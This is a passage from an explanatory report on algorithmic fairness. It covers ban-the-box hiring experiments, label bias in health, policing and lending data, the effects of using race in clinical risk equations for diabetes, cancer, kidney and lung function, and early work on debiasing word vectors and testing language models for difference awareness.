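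Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested the effect of laws that bar employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. They sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect in 2015. The applicants were young men with distinctively black or white names, randomly assigned a felony conviction or none. Among employers that had asked about records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants before the laws and 43% more afterwards.

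An earlier version, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2016), put the second figure at 45%. It used employers that had never asked about records as a comparison, to allow for other changes over the same months. Black applicants without a record lost callbacks and white applicants with a record gained them, as one would expect if employers had started using race to guess who had a record.

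Their guesses seem to have been badly exaggerated. When employers could see whether applicants had a conviction, they called back 13.4% of those without one and 8.2% of those with one. Agan and Starr cite an estimate that 25% of black Americans and 6% of other Americans have a felony conviction. If employers had applied those averages correctly, they would have called back about 12.1% of black applicants and 13.1% of white applicants, so white applicants would have received only 8% more callbacks. This calculation is rough, because conviction rates among young men applying for low-paid work may differ from those in the whole population. Still, even if employers had assumed that every black applicant and no white applicant had a record, white applicants would have received only 63% more callbacks.

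Because a callback does not always lead to a job, other researchers looked at employment. Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of “Ban the Box”*, compared places that adopted the policies at different times. Young black and Hispanic men without college degrees became significantly less likely to have a job. Doleac reports that the decline persisted for several years and that earlier trends did not explain it.

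Later work casts doubt on that result. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) corrected errors in the coding of the laws. Estimates from the Current Population Survey, a monthly US survey, barely changed. But the American Community Survey no longer showed a significant effect, even though it is much larger, which should make an effect of the size found in the first survey easier to detect.

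Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the monthly data to 2019, when far more of the laws covered private employers. For black men aged 25 to 34 without a four-year degree, they again found that employment fell by three to four percentage points where a law was in force between 2004 and 2014, close to Doleac and Hansen's estimate. But between 2014 and 2019 it rose by about two points, and over the whole period the laws had no statistically significant effect. The early fall came mainly from laws that covered only state employees, and Kaestner and Wang consider an effect that large implausible.

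They suggest that weak enforcement may explain why the laws had so little effect on employment. In one survey of the Minneapolis-St Paul area, 21% of businesses asked about criminal records on their application forms in 2016, despite the ban. Agan and Starr measured callbacks at employers that had actually removed the question, mostly large chains, so both results can be true. Their experiment is good evidence that employers who cannot see a record may judge applicants by race instead, but it is uncertain whether the laws reduced black men's employment overall.

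## Is the lost signal true, or a product of biased records?

Corbett-Davies and colleagues observed arrests for violent crime in Broward County, not the crimes themselves, so the 9% increase they estimated is an increase in crimes that lead to an arrest. Other estimates of lost accuracy have the same limitation, because they compare predictions with recorded outcomes, and records can be wrong more often for one group than for another, a problem called label bias. Where label bias exists, a correction may remove information about how the records were kept, and a model that looks less accurate when measured against those records may describe people better.

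Labels can be biased because the record measures the wrong thing or misses more cases in one group than in another. The record may also cover only selected people or reflect the effects of earlier predictions.

### A wrong target

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm used to choose patients for these programmes. The algorithm predicts how much each patient's care will cost, which health systems treat as a measure of need.

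At one large hospital, patients whose algorithm scores reached the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration. At that score, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions, so a model that predicted costs accurately would understate black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers to care, lower trust and doctors' perceptions as possible reasons for the lower costs.

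The researchers then trained new models that differed only in what they predicted, and compared the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target makes the model less accurate at finding expensive patients but more accurate at finding sick ones. The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation. Black patients' share of those who automatically qualified would rise from 17.7% to 46.5% if the hospital kept replacing healthier white patients with sicker black patients until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation uses illnesses recorded after the algorithm made its predictions, so the smaller figure of 26.7% is a better guide to what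 a model could achieve.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Training the model to predict a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, without removing any information from its inputs.

### Unequal detection

Suppose 20% of the people in each of two groups commit an offence in a given year. Police patrol one group's area heavily and record 80% of the offences there, but only 40% of those in the other area. The recorded base rates are 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% and 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, so the first group appears to offend twice as often.

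Some of the information in the record is still true. Suppose half of each group is under 25, and younger people offend more.

| Age | True rate in both groups | Recorded rate, heavy patrols | Recorded rate, light patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| 25 and over | 15% | 12% | 6% |

In both areas, the recorded rate for younger people is 1.67 times the rate for older people, which matches the true ratio. The age signal is real, but the twofold difference between the groups is an artefact. A model that uses both would rank an older person from the heavily patrolled area (12%) above a younger person from the other area (10%), although the younger person is more likely to offend.

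A group-blind model with no proxies would predict 15% for younger people and 9% for older people. Its mean squared error is 0.0017 higher than that of the model that uses group membership when measured against the record, but 0.0017 lower when measured against true offending. In this example, removing group information appears to make the predictions less accurate but actually makes them more accurate by the same amount.

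However, the record would look the same if the groups truly offended at rates of 20% and 10% and police recorded 80% of offences in both areas. The next table shows the average squared distance between each model's predictions and the true risks.

| Model | Equal offending, unequal recording | Unequal offending, equal recording |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the group | 0.0085 | 0.0011 |
| Group-blind | 0.0068 | 0.0036 |

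Removing group information helps if the lost signal is a product of biased records and does harm if the signal is true. More data of the same kind can't show which is the case.

Proxies carry part of a false difference back into the model. According to *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), if labels favour men by a fixed average amount, a model inherits that amount multiplied by how far its inputs reveal sex. This is added to any bias the model would have had with correct labels. In the policing example, suppose the average chance of belonging to the heavily patrolled group, as estimated from proxies, is 70% for its members and 30% for everyone else. The difference is 0.4, so the 8-point gap in the record would produce a gap of 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points in the predictions.

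Arrest data can understate offending by black people relative to white people, the opposite of the bias people often expect. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 US states, each with one victim and one offender. Police arrested 56% of the white offenders and 42% of the black offenders. The gap was widest for aggravated assault (62% of white offenders and 44% of black offenders) and robbery (36% and 19%), and much smaller for murder (73% and 67%) and rape (27% and 25%).

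Much of the difference came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were black. Within each area, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with black victims, or that people who distrust the police cooperate less, but they could not tell from their data.

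There is evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. A model trained on drug arrests could therefore overstate black defendants' risk, while one trained on arrests for robbery or assault could understate it. An engineer who knows only that arrest data are biased cannot tell which way to correct them.

### Missing outcomes and feedback

A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) describes a common remedy, which is to weight each observed case by the inverse of its chance of selection. If a bank approved one in ten applicants of a certain kind, each of those borrowers counts as ten people. If it approved one in 200, a single default counts as 200 defaults, so the estimate becomes unreliable. The method can't be used for kinds of applicants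 the bank never approved, because there are no repayment records to weight.

Weights based on the application file also miss anything that loan officers noticed but did not write down. Suppose the officers demanded a more impressive interview from applicants in group B. The borrowers in B would then repay more often than rejected applicants with identical files would have, and the bank's data would make B look too safe. If the officers had been stricter with group A, the data would make A look too safe instead.

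Some groups also have less informative records. Fallah and colleagues cite research by Blattner and Nelson showing that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups. This fault in the features can make predictions worse for a group even if the bank records every default correctly.

Predictions can also affect the data from which later models learn. In the policing example, suppose the two areas have equal true offence rates, but one has twice as many patrols. If the chance that police record an offence is proportional to the number of patrols, they will record twice as many offences there. If they then use those counts to divide the next year's patrols, the two-to-one split will continue, and the records will match the forecast every year. If police instead moved every spare patrol to the area with more recorded offences, the gap would widen.

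### When a fairness constraint repairs the record

A fairness constraint can sometimes undo label bias even when no one has measured the bias. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved this in *Recovering from Biased Data* for equal opportunity, the part of separation that requires equal true-positive rates.

For example, suppose a bank has 3,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B, and good and bad loans matter equally. The best rule accepts half of each group. 80% of the people it accepts would repay, and so would 20% of those it rejects. But the bank's records wrongly list half of B's repayers as defaulters. Of the 500 people in B whom the best rule accepts, 400 would repay, but the records list only 200 as repayers.

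A model that minimises recorded errors would reject everyone in B. It would make fewer recorded errors there than the best rule (250 instead of 350) but more real errors (500 instead of 200).

Equal opportunity prevents this. Because the mislabelling is random, the best rule still accepts 80% of the recorded repayers in B (200 out of 250), the same share as in A. If the model rejected everyone in B, it would have to reject everyone in A too, which would add 900 errors in A and remove only 100 recorded errors in B. The model therefore keeps the best rule.

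The result depends on strong assumptions. The best rule must accept the same share of each group and be wrong equally often in both. It must also be wrong equally often about the people it accepts and the people it rejects. Together, these conditions mean that the true base rates must be equal. B's repayers must also be mislabelled at random. If B makes up at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong about fewer than a quarter of people, the method works however many of B's repayers are mislabelled, as long as some are labelled correctly. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) shows that Blum and Stangl's exact conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. It also extends the result to other kinds of data if the best rule is already fair and meets a robustness condition.

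Full separation would forbid the best rule in this example, because that rule accepts 40% of recorded defaulters in B but only 20% in A. The extra "defaulters" in B are repayers whom the record mislabels. Independence would work, because mislabelling people does not change how many the rule accepts, although Blum and Stangl describe it as inadequate for this kind of bias. But if half of B's repayers were missing from the data rather than mislabelled, a perfect rule would accept a third of the remaining people in B and half of those in A, so independence would forbid it. Sharma and Deshpande derive exact conditions under which independence recovers the best rule.

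Reweighting the data is another option. Blum and Stangl show that giving B's recorded repayers more weight can correct for repayers who are missing or mislabelled, but can fail when the data have both faults. *How to be fair?* (2024) reports that a standard reweighting method corrected selection bias but not label bias.

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tested the same idea by simulation. They started with labels they treated as true, added label bias, and trained models on the result. Fairer models were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary model when measured against the biased labels, but they were more accurate when measured against the true labels, and their lead grew with the amount of label bias. The researchers assumed that the true outcome did not depend on group membership.

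*ABCFair* (2024) found a similar reversal with real rather than simulated labels, in a school performance dataset that has both biased and less biased labels. Methods that did better in the usual comparison of fairness and accuracy did worse on the less biased labels. A bank that chose its correction method by accuracy on biased records could therefore choose a worse method.

### When the difference is real

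The same constraints can do harm if the recorded difference is true. In the first loan example, the groups' repayment rates did differ, and equalising the selection rates lowered the bank's accuracy by 4.3 points.

Wick and colleagues tested fairness constraints on COMPAS data, leaving the difference between the groups in the labels they treated as true. The constraints lowered accuracy at first and improved it only after the researchers had added a large amount of label bias. In another simulation, the training data contained too few positive cases from the protected group, and two correction methods overcompensated, disadvantaging the other group. A third method avoided this by enforcing equal selection rates on representative unlabelled data.

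The chance that a recorded difference is false depends on the outcome. Hospitals rarely make mistakes about whether a patient died, and banks keep precise records of missed payments, at least for people they lent to. A difference in these outcomes is much harder to dismiss as an artefact of the records than a difference in drug arrests. The quality of clinical records can still differ by race, which matters for medical risk scores. Even a well-recorded outcome can be the wrong target. Obermeyer and colleagues note that judging hospitals by death rates penalises those that serve poor or non-white populations.

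A real difference may also have an unjust cause, as in the earlier example of accurate income data from a society that underpays women. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, give the example of a disabled borrower who struggles to repay a loan because employers discriminate against disabled people. The missed payments are real, so a lender that ignores information predicting them will make less accurate predictions, however strong the moral case for ignoring it.

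### Audits that can tell the cases apart

Standard accuracy tests are poor at detecting label bias. Ceccon and colleagues deliberately mislabelled positive cases in the disadvantaged racial group in COMPAS data. When 20% of these cases were mislabelled, a logistic regression's balanced accuracy (the average of its true-positive and true-negative rates) went from 0.67 to 0.68. It fell to 0.58 only when 80% were mislabelled.

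A useful audit needs evidence that does not share the suspected bias. To check whether cost was a good stand-in for need, Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients' blood pressure, blood sugar and other test results. By these measures too, Black patients were less healthy than white patients with the same risk score, so the gap was not merely a product of how doctors recorded diagnoses.

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, re-examined synthetic data that Obermeyer's team had released. They converted the commercial score into a prediction of how many chronic conditions a patient had. The prediction was accurate on average, but it underestimated the number for black patients by 0.65 conditions more than for white patients. In a new model trained on health, the gap was 0.13. They stress that this audit worked only because the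 data included a better outcome than cost.

Their audit also found that the score underestimated illness in both races among patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, a group that black patients were more likely to be in. Within this group, the score still underestimated black patients' number of conditions by 0.61 more than white patients'. Better predictions for the sickest patients would therefore help black patients disproportionately, but might not close the gap.

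For arrests, an auditor can start with offences that victims report and check how many lead to an arrest in each group. Earlier researchers found that victims' reports and arrest records gave roughly the same racial mix of violent offenders. Fogliato and colleagues learned more by following individual incidents, and found differences between cities and types of crime. Their method still misses offences that nobody reports to the police.

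A bank can check for selective labels by lending to a random sample of people it would normally refuse. In the first loan example, an estimated 14.3% of those who fail the test in group B would repay. If the bank lent to 200 of them, about 29 should repay. If 80 did, the estimate was much too low. This check is expensive, since about 171 of the 200 loans would go bad if the estimate were right. Police could similarly check for feedback by assigning some patrols at random instead of following the forecast.

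When no better outcome measure is available, an auditor can look for systematic disagreement between a model's predictions and the recorded labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested this approach on image data and found that it could detect moderate label bias. The approach became less sensitive when the model had learned the errors in the labels, or when real differences between groups caused most of the disagreement. Even a small set of correct labels gave more direct evidence.

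## Does leaving race out of medical formulas help or harm patients?

When a bank misjudges applicants, it loses money on bad loans, while applicants are harmed by wrongful refusals. In medicine, both kinds of error harm the patient. Underestimating risk can leave a disease untreated, and overestimating it can lead to needless tests and drugs. Patients therefore benefit from accurate predictions, which makes it harder to justify discarding a feature that improves accuracy. Even so, a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from formulas that use race, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026).

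### What a race term changes

Some formulas use race, along with facts such as age and blood pressure, to predict disease. Others use it to interpret a test, by changing either the estimate calculated from a blood sample or the range of results considered healthy. Removing race from a formula matters most for patients near a treatment threshold.

Suppose doctors recommend statins, which lower cholesterol, to anyone whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is above 7.5%. Among patients with the same age, blood pressure and cholesterol, the risk is 9% for black patients and 6.5% for white patients, and a fifth of these patients are black. A formula without race gives all of them 7%, so the black patients lose a recommendation that would have helped them. If half were black, it would give everyone 7.75%, and the white patients would get a drug they don't need. Patients whose risk is far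 from 7.5% get the same advice with or without race in the formula.

### The argument for keeping race

Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, concludes that race-free formulas would harm patients of all races. The reasoning is that extra information can't make the best available decision worse, and it helps whenever it changes which treatment is best. The same reasoning applies to a lender that knows an applicant's group.

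In a 2020 article, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones warned that many race-adjusted formulas could direct more care to white patients than to minority patients. They asked doctors to look for a plausible causal mechanism before accepting such an adjustment. Manski replied that prediction needs only a statistical association. For example, a family history of breast cancer helps predict the disease whether the link comes from shared genes, shared surroundings or both.

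That argument is right about prediction, but it assumes that the formula's probabilities are accurate within each group, which small or poor studies can't guarantee. It also assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's, which is untrue of organ transplants. And adding race can't fix a formula that predicts the wrong thing, such as the cost-based score that Obermeyer's team examined.

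### How much the choice changes care

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, measured the effects of removing race from predictions of diabetes risk. They used survey and laboratory data on about 18,000 US adults, and recommended screening when the predicted risk was above about 1.5%. Without race, the model underestimated risk for Asian Americans and overestimated it for white Americans. About 2% of Asian Americans with a predicted risk of 1% had diabetes, compared with just under 1.5% of white Americans with a predicted risk of 2%. Adding family history, income and other factors to the model did not solve the problem.

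Yet 84% of Asian, 93% of white, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of black Americans got the same screening recommendation with or without race. Coots and colleagues set the cost of screening at $100, including time off work, and the benefit of finding a case at $7,000. With those values, using race was worth about $7.70 per Asian American and $1.60 per white American, but only four or five cents per black or Hispanic American.

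In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025), the same team studied three more decisions: prescribing statins, prescribing drugs that prevent breast cancer, and scanning for lung cancer. The researchers measured net benefit, which adds 1 for each treated person who has the disease or would develop it, and subtracts a fixed amount equal to the treatment threshold for everyone treated. At a threshold of 7.5%, treating someone with a 9% risk has an expected net benefit of 0.09 − 0.075 = 0.015, and treating someone with a risk of exactly 7.5% has an expected net benefit of zero.

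| Disease | Threshold | Same decision with or without race | Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | Gain from adding race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The gains are small because few decisions change, and those that do affect people near the threshold, who have little to gain or lose. For cardiovascular disease, the decision changed for 2% of people, and their average gain was 0.01, which means their risks were only about one percentage point from the threshold on average. The largest gain for any racial group, across all three diseases, was 17 per 10,000.

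Using race makes a bigger difference when treatment is scarce. If only people with a cardiovascular risk above 12% could get statins, using race would raise the net benefit for black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from a baseline of 533. Everyone near that cut-off would clearly benefit from treatment, so giving it to the wrong person loses more benefit. A hospital that rations care therefore has a stronger reason to use race than a doctor advising one patient.

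These estimates assume that the race-based formulas are accurate. Coots and colleagues also created the race-free versions by averaging the original predictions over race. A newly trained formula could use other information to make up some of the loss. A separate study of 477,558 patients, *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024), trained a diabetes model without ethnicity. That model underestimated risk for Asian patients and gave them less net benefit than a model with ethnicity.

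For ordinary advice about diabetes or heart disease, the evidence slightly favours keeping race in the formulas, but other considerations could easily outweigh the gain, such as the loss of trust in medicine that Coots and colleagues mention. Cardiology has already moved towards leaving race out. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations omit it, and in *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (Undark, 2026), a doctor welcomes new race-neutral guidelines on heart disease after years of having to ask patients their race or guess it.

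### Cancer models with and without race

A race term can also fail to improve decisions because researchers have too few patients to estimate its effect well. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 people in Southern California who had undergone surgery for colorectal cancer. Doctors could use a model that predicts recurrence to decide how closely to monitor each patient. Within three years, the cancer returned in 13.8% of black, 13.0% of Hispanic, 12.5% of Asian or Pacific Islander and 9.5% of white patients.

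One model left race out, and another included it and let its effect vary with cancer stage. The table shows what happens if doctors closely monitor everyone with a predicted risk above 5%. Net benefit is given as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| Patients | Recurrences missed without race | Recurrences missed with race | Net benefit without race | Net benefit with race | Net benefit of monitoring everyone |
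|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 62.7% | 60.4% | 50.5% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 72.5% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 65.2% | 66.2% | 67.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 65.7% | 67.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 7.2% | 7.3% | 65.4% | 64.6% | 59.8% |

Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may lead to worse care for minority patients. The model with race missed roughly nine or ten fewer recurrences among minority patients than the model without it, but roughly ten more among white patients. Adding race also widened the largest gap between groups in false-positive rates from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points.

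The model that included race had lower net benefit than the one without it for white patients, for black patients and overall. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone was better than using either model. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that including race does harm, but it supports keeping race less strongly than its conclusion suggests. Two more complex models, which let race change the effect of every other factor, had lower net benefit overall than either simpler model. Manski's argument applies to known probabilities, whereas these models estimated the effect of race from minority groups of 490 to 937 patients each.

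A model that predicts the risk of advanced breast cancer showed a similar trade-off. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* reports that leaving race out made the predicted risk too high for some groups and too low for others. With race included, the model identified more of the black and Hispanic women who would develop advanced cancer, but fewer of the Asian and white women who would.

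### Correcting for uneven records

The case for a race term is stronger when medical records are less reliable for one group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson studied 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States for *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024). Black participants were slightly more likely than white participants to develop colorectal cancer within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%). But they were less likely to report a close relative with the disease (5.9% against 8.4%), and more likely not to know whether they had one.

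A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants but made no measurable difference among black participants. A race-blind model has to use one estimate for both groups, here an increase of 26%, which is too low for white participants and too high for black participants. The model also underestimated risk for black participants overall.

Zink and colleagues added race to the model and let the effect of family history differ by race. This raised black participants' share of the riskiest half from 66.1% to 74.4%, so more of them would qualify if a programme screened only that half. The model ranked people only slightly better, with the AUC rising from 0.606 to 0.613.

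Unreported family histories probably don't explain the whole difference. If black participants had affected relatives as often as white participants and some simply failed to report them, a reported history would still raise their odds of cancer by about 70%, because few of the people who reported no history would actually have one. Some reports may be wrong in other ways, or family history may predict less for another reason. Based on their checks, Zink and colleagues considered underreporting an important contributor, though not necessarily the only one. *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race*, which covers growths that are cancerous or may become so, also found family history useful in the model for white patients but not in the one for black patients.

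A race term is a reasonable fix here because it directs more screening to a group with more cancer. Better family histories would help more, because they would also show which black patients were at higher risk.

### Kidney function

Doctors use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for black patients, because black participants in the underlying studies had better kidney function, on average, than other people with the same creatinine level. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* recounts how researchers later questioned this use of race and the reasons given for it, such as muscle mass.

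Suppose a black patient's estimate is 55 without the multiplier and 64 with it. Because 64 is above the usual cut-off of 60 for chronic kidney disease, a doctor could miss the diagnosis. The multiplier can also delay a transplant. US patients with advanced disease start to build up waiting time when their estimate falls to 20. With the multiplier, a black patient's unadjusted estimate has to fall to 17.3. If it falls by 2 a year, the patient qualifies about 16 months later.

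In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) found such a delay among 1,658 black adults with chronic kidney disease. They also found that the common estimates did not match directly measured kidney function well.

*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes how a task force from two US kidney organisations compared 26 approaches. In 2021 the task force recommended an equation refitted without race. But one equation for everyone is a compromise between the groups. Khor and colleagues cite evidence that omitting race leads to greater underestimates of kidney function in black patients than in white patients. An underestimate can lead a doctor to reduce or withhold a drug unnecessarily, and dosing was among the concerns raised about the change.

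Critics of the multiplier argued that as long as the cause of the creatinine difference was uncertain, doctors should prefer the approach less likely to worsen existing inequalities, such as the higher rate of kidney failure among Black Americans. This argument depends on which error does more harm, so it can hold even if the race-free equation is somewhat less accurate. A second blood marker, cystatin C, may reduce the conflict by improving the estimate without using race.

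Since July 2022, US transplant programmes have had to use race-neutral estimates, according to OPTN, the national transplant network. Black candidates who were already on the list can claim the waiting time they would have had under such an estimate. In a 2026 study described by HealthDay, Khazanchi and colleagues examined 181,314 candidates and found that 21,119 had received corrections by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among black candidates (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0, according to ConsultantLive).

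That is good evidence that the old estimates had affected who got a kidney, but it shows the effect of restoring lost waiting time, not the accuracy of the new equation. Donated kidneys are scarce, so moving one candidate up the list moves others down. The correction also depends on old laboratory results. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that only 109 of 274 eligible patients at one transplant centre had received extra time, while 104 lacked the necessary records.

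### Lung function

In a common lung test, a patient blows into a device called a spirometer, and the doctor compares the amount of air with what is expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Equations published in 2012 also took race into account and gave lower expected amounts for black patients. Suppose a black patient breathes out 3.0 litres, and the expected amount is 3.5 litres when race is included and 3.9 litres when it isn't. Doctors typically consider anything below 80% of the expected amount abnormal, so this patient's result would be normal with race included (86%) but abnormal without it (77%).

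Researchers compared the 2012 equations with race-neutral ones in data on 369,077 people. If every US lung test used the race-neutral equations, one broad class of impairment would be diagnosed 141% more often among black people and 69% less often among white people. Yet the two sets of equations predicted symptoms, new disease and death about equally well; their AUCs differed by at most about 0.01.

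These findings are compatible. The switch moves most results within a racial group in the same direction, so it hardly changes which patients in the group appear to have the worst lungs. At a fixed cut-off, however, it identifies more of the black patients who are ill and also produces more false alarms among black patients who are not. Both numbers fall for white patients.

A new diagnosis can help or harm someone, depending on what follows from it. The researchers projected that annual disability payments would rise by $1.1 billion for black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for white veterans. But about 754,000 black adults could become ineligible for firefighting jobs, while 1.27 million white adults could become eligible. In another study, surgeons were less likely to recommend lung-cancer surgery to black patients when they interpreted the tests with race-neutral equations. That could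 deny some patients a cure and spare others serious complications.

Manski's point that a predictor need not be a cause is less helpful here, because these equations set the standard for healthy lung function. If pollution or poverty has damaged the lungs of many black people who count as healthy, a race-specific standard treats the damage as normal. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) notes that low lung function has similar implications for mortality in different racial groups. It also notes that race-adjusted equations may lead doctors to underestimate the severity of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and miss emphysema in black patients. Some of the results that become abnormal when race is removed may therefore reflect real disease.

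*Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* is less favourable to the race-neutral equations, reporting a false-positive rate of 15% for one pattern of impairment. But it measures them against the race-specific equations, so it counts a disagreement as an error even if the race-specific equation was wrong. Lung function is the strongest case here for removing race, because removal barely affects prediction and the old standard may have hidden disease.

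Researchers are also trying to replace race with the individual traits it stands in for. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) proposes a method that looks for measurable factors behind the differences between racial groups and uses them in equations instead of race. The paper applies the method to about 160,000 adults in Britain and the United States with no recent respiratory symptoms and no history of smoking or lung disease, and compares the new equations with the race-adjusted ones on several datasets. Someone still has to decide which factors belong in a standard of health. Adjusting for body proportions would help a doctor recognise healthy lungs, but adjusting for exposure to pollution would again treat damage as normal.

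## Do bias-corrected language and image models misstate real group differences?

A credit score or a kidney formula predicts one thing, so researchers can measure how a correction changes its accuracy. A general language model has no single outcome to predict or threshold to apply. People might use the same model to find out what share of nurses are women, write a story about a nurse, and screen applications for a nursing job. A correction built into the model affects all three tasks, but the statistic should be accurate, the story has no correct answer, and the screening decision shouldn't depend on the applicant's sex.

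A model can describe a group accurately without treating its members differently. In the figures that Danks and London cite, women made up 7.8% of US aerospace engineers, and a model that reports this figure is accurate. But the figure doesn't justify scoring a woman's application below an identical one from a man, because it measures the share of engineers who are women, not the chance that a woman who applies can do the job.

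### Removing gender from word vectors

The first language systems that researchers tried to debias in this way used word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers calculated from the words that tend to appear near a given word, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan showed that vectors trained on web text reflected human stereotypes. They also compared the distances between the vectors for occupations and female names with US labour statistics, according to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019).

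The vectors contained real information about the workforce. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.57 between the gender associations of 62 occupations and the actual shares of men and women in those jobs in the United Kingdom. But the vectors also contained stereotypes. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) reports that when researchers predicted the gender associations from both the real shares and people's ratings of how stereotypical each job was, only the ratings were a significant predictor.

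*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) introduced a well-known early correction for word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. The method finds the direction from "he" to "she" and removes it from the vectors of words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse". Real employment shares and stereotypes both affect a word's position along that direction, so the correction can't remove the stereotype without also removing the information about employment.

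It also left much of the gender information in place. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two such methods in *Lipstick on a Pig* and could still recover gender from the distances between the supposedly neutral words. For example, "nurse" might no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but still be close to "receptionist" and other jobs that people associate with women. They concluded that the methods mostly hid the bias.

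### Testing whether models recognise differences

Chatbot developers can also try to correct bias through training or written instructions. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for treating all groups alike. They argue that a fair model must also recognise when groups differ, an ability they call difference awareness.

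Wang and colleagues divide fairness tests into three kinds. Descriptive tests measure knowledge of facts, and normative tests require judgements that depend on values. Correlation tests, such as asking a model to complete "The woman worked as...", don't specify a right answer because they leave open whether it should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. For this reason, the researchers built four descriptive and four normative tests but no correlation tests.

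| Test | Kind | Example | Basis for the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | Descriptive | Which of two countries has a larger share of Christians? | Pew Research Center data |
| Occupation | Descriptive | Which group is overrepresented in this job? | US labour statistics |
| Law | Descriptive | To which group could a synagogue restrict its search for a director? | US law |
| Asylum | Descriptive | Do Catholics or Protestants from Mexico have the stronger claim? | Data on religious discrimination |
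| Assumptions | Normative | Which of two assumptions about people is more harmful? | Assumptions that fit stereotypes do more harm |
| Phrases | Normative | Which of two phrases is more harmful? | Insults to marginalised groups do more harm |
| Affirmative action | Normative | Which group should employers make more effort to recruit? | Past discrimination justifies extra effort |
| Cultural appropriation | Normative | Who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume contest? | Exploiting another group's culture is harmful |

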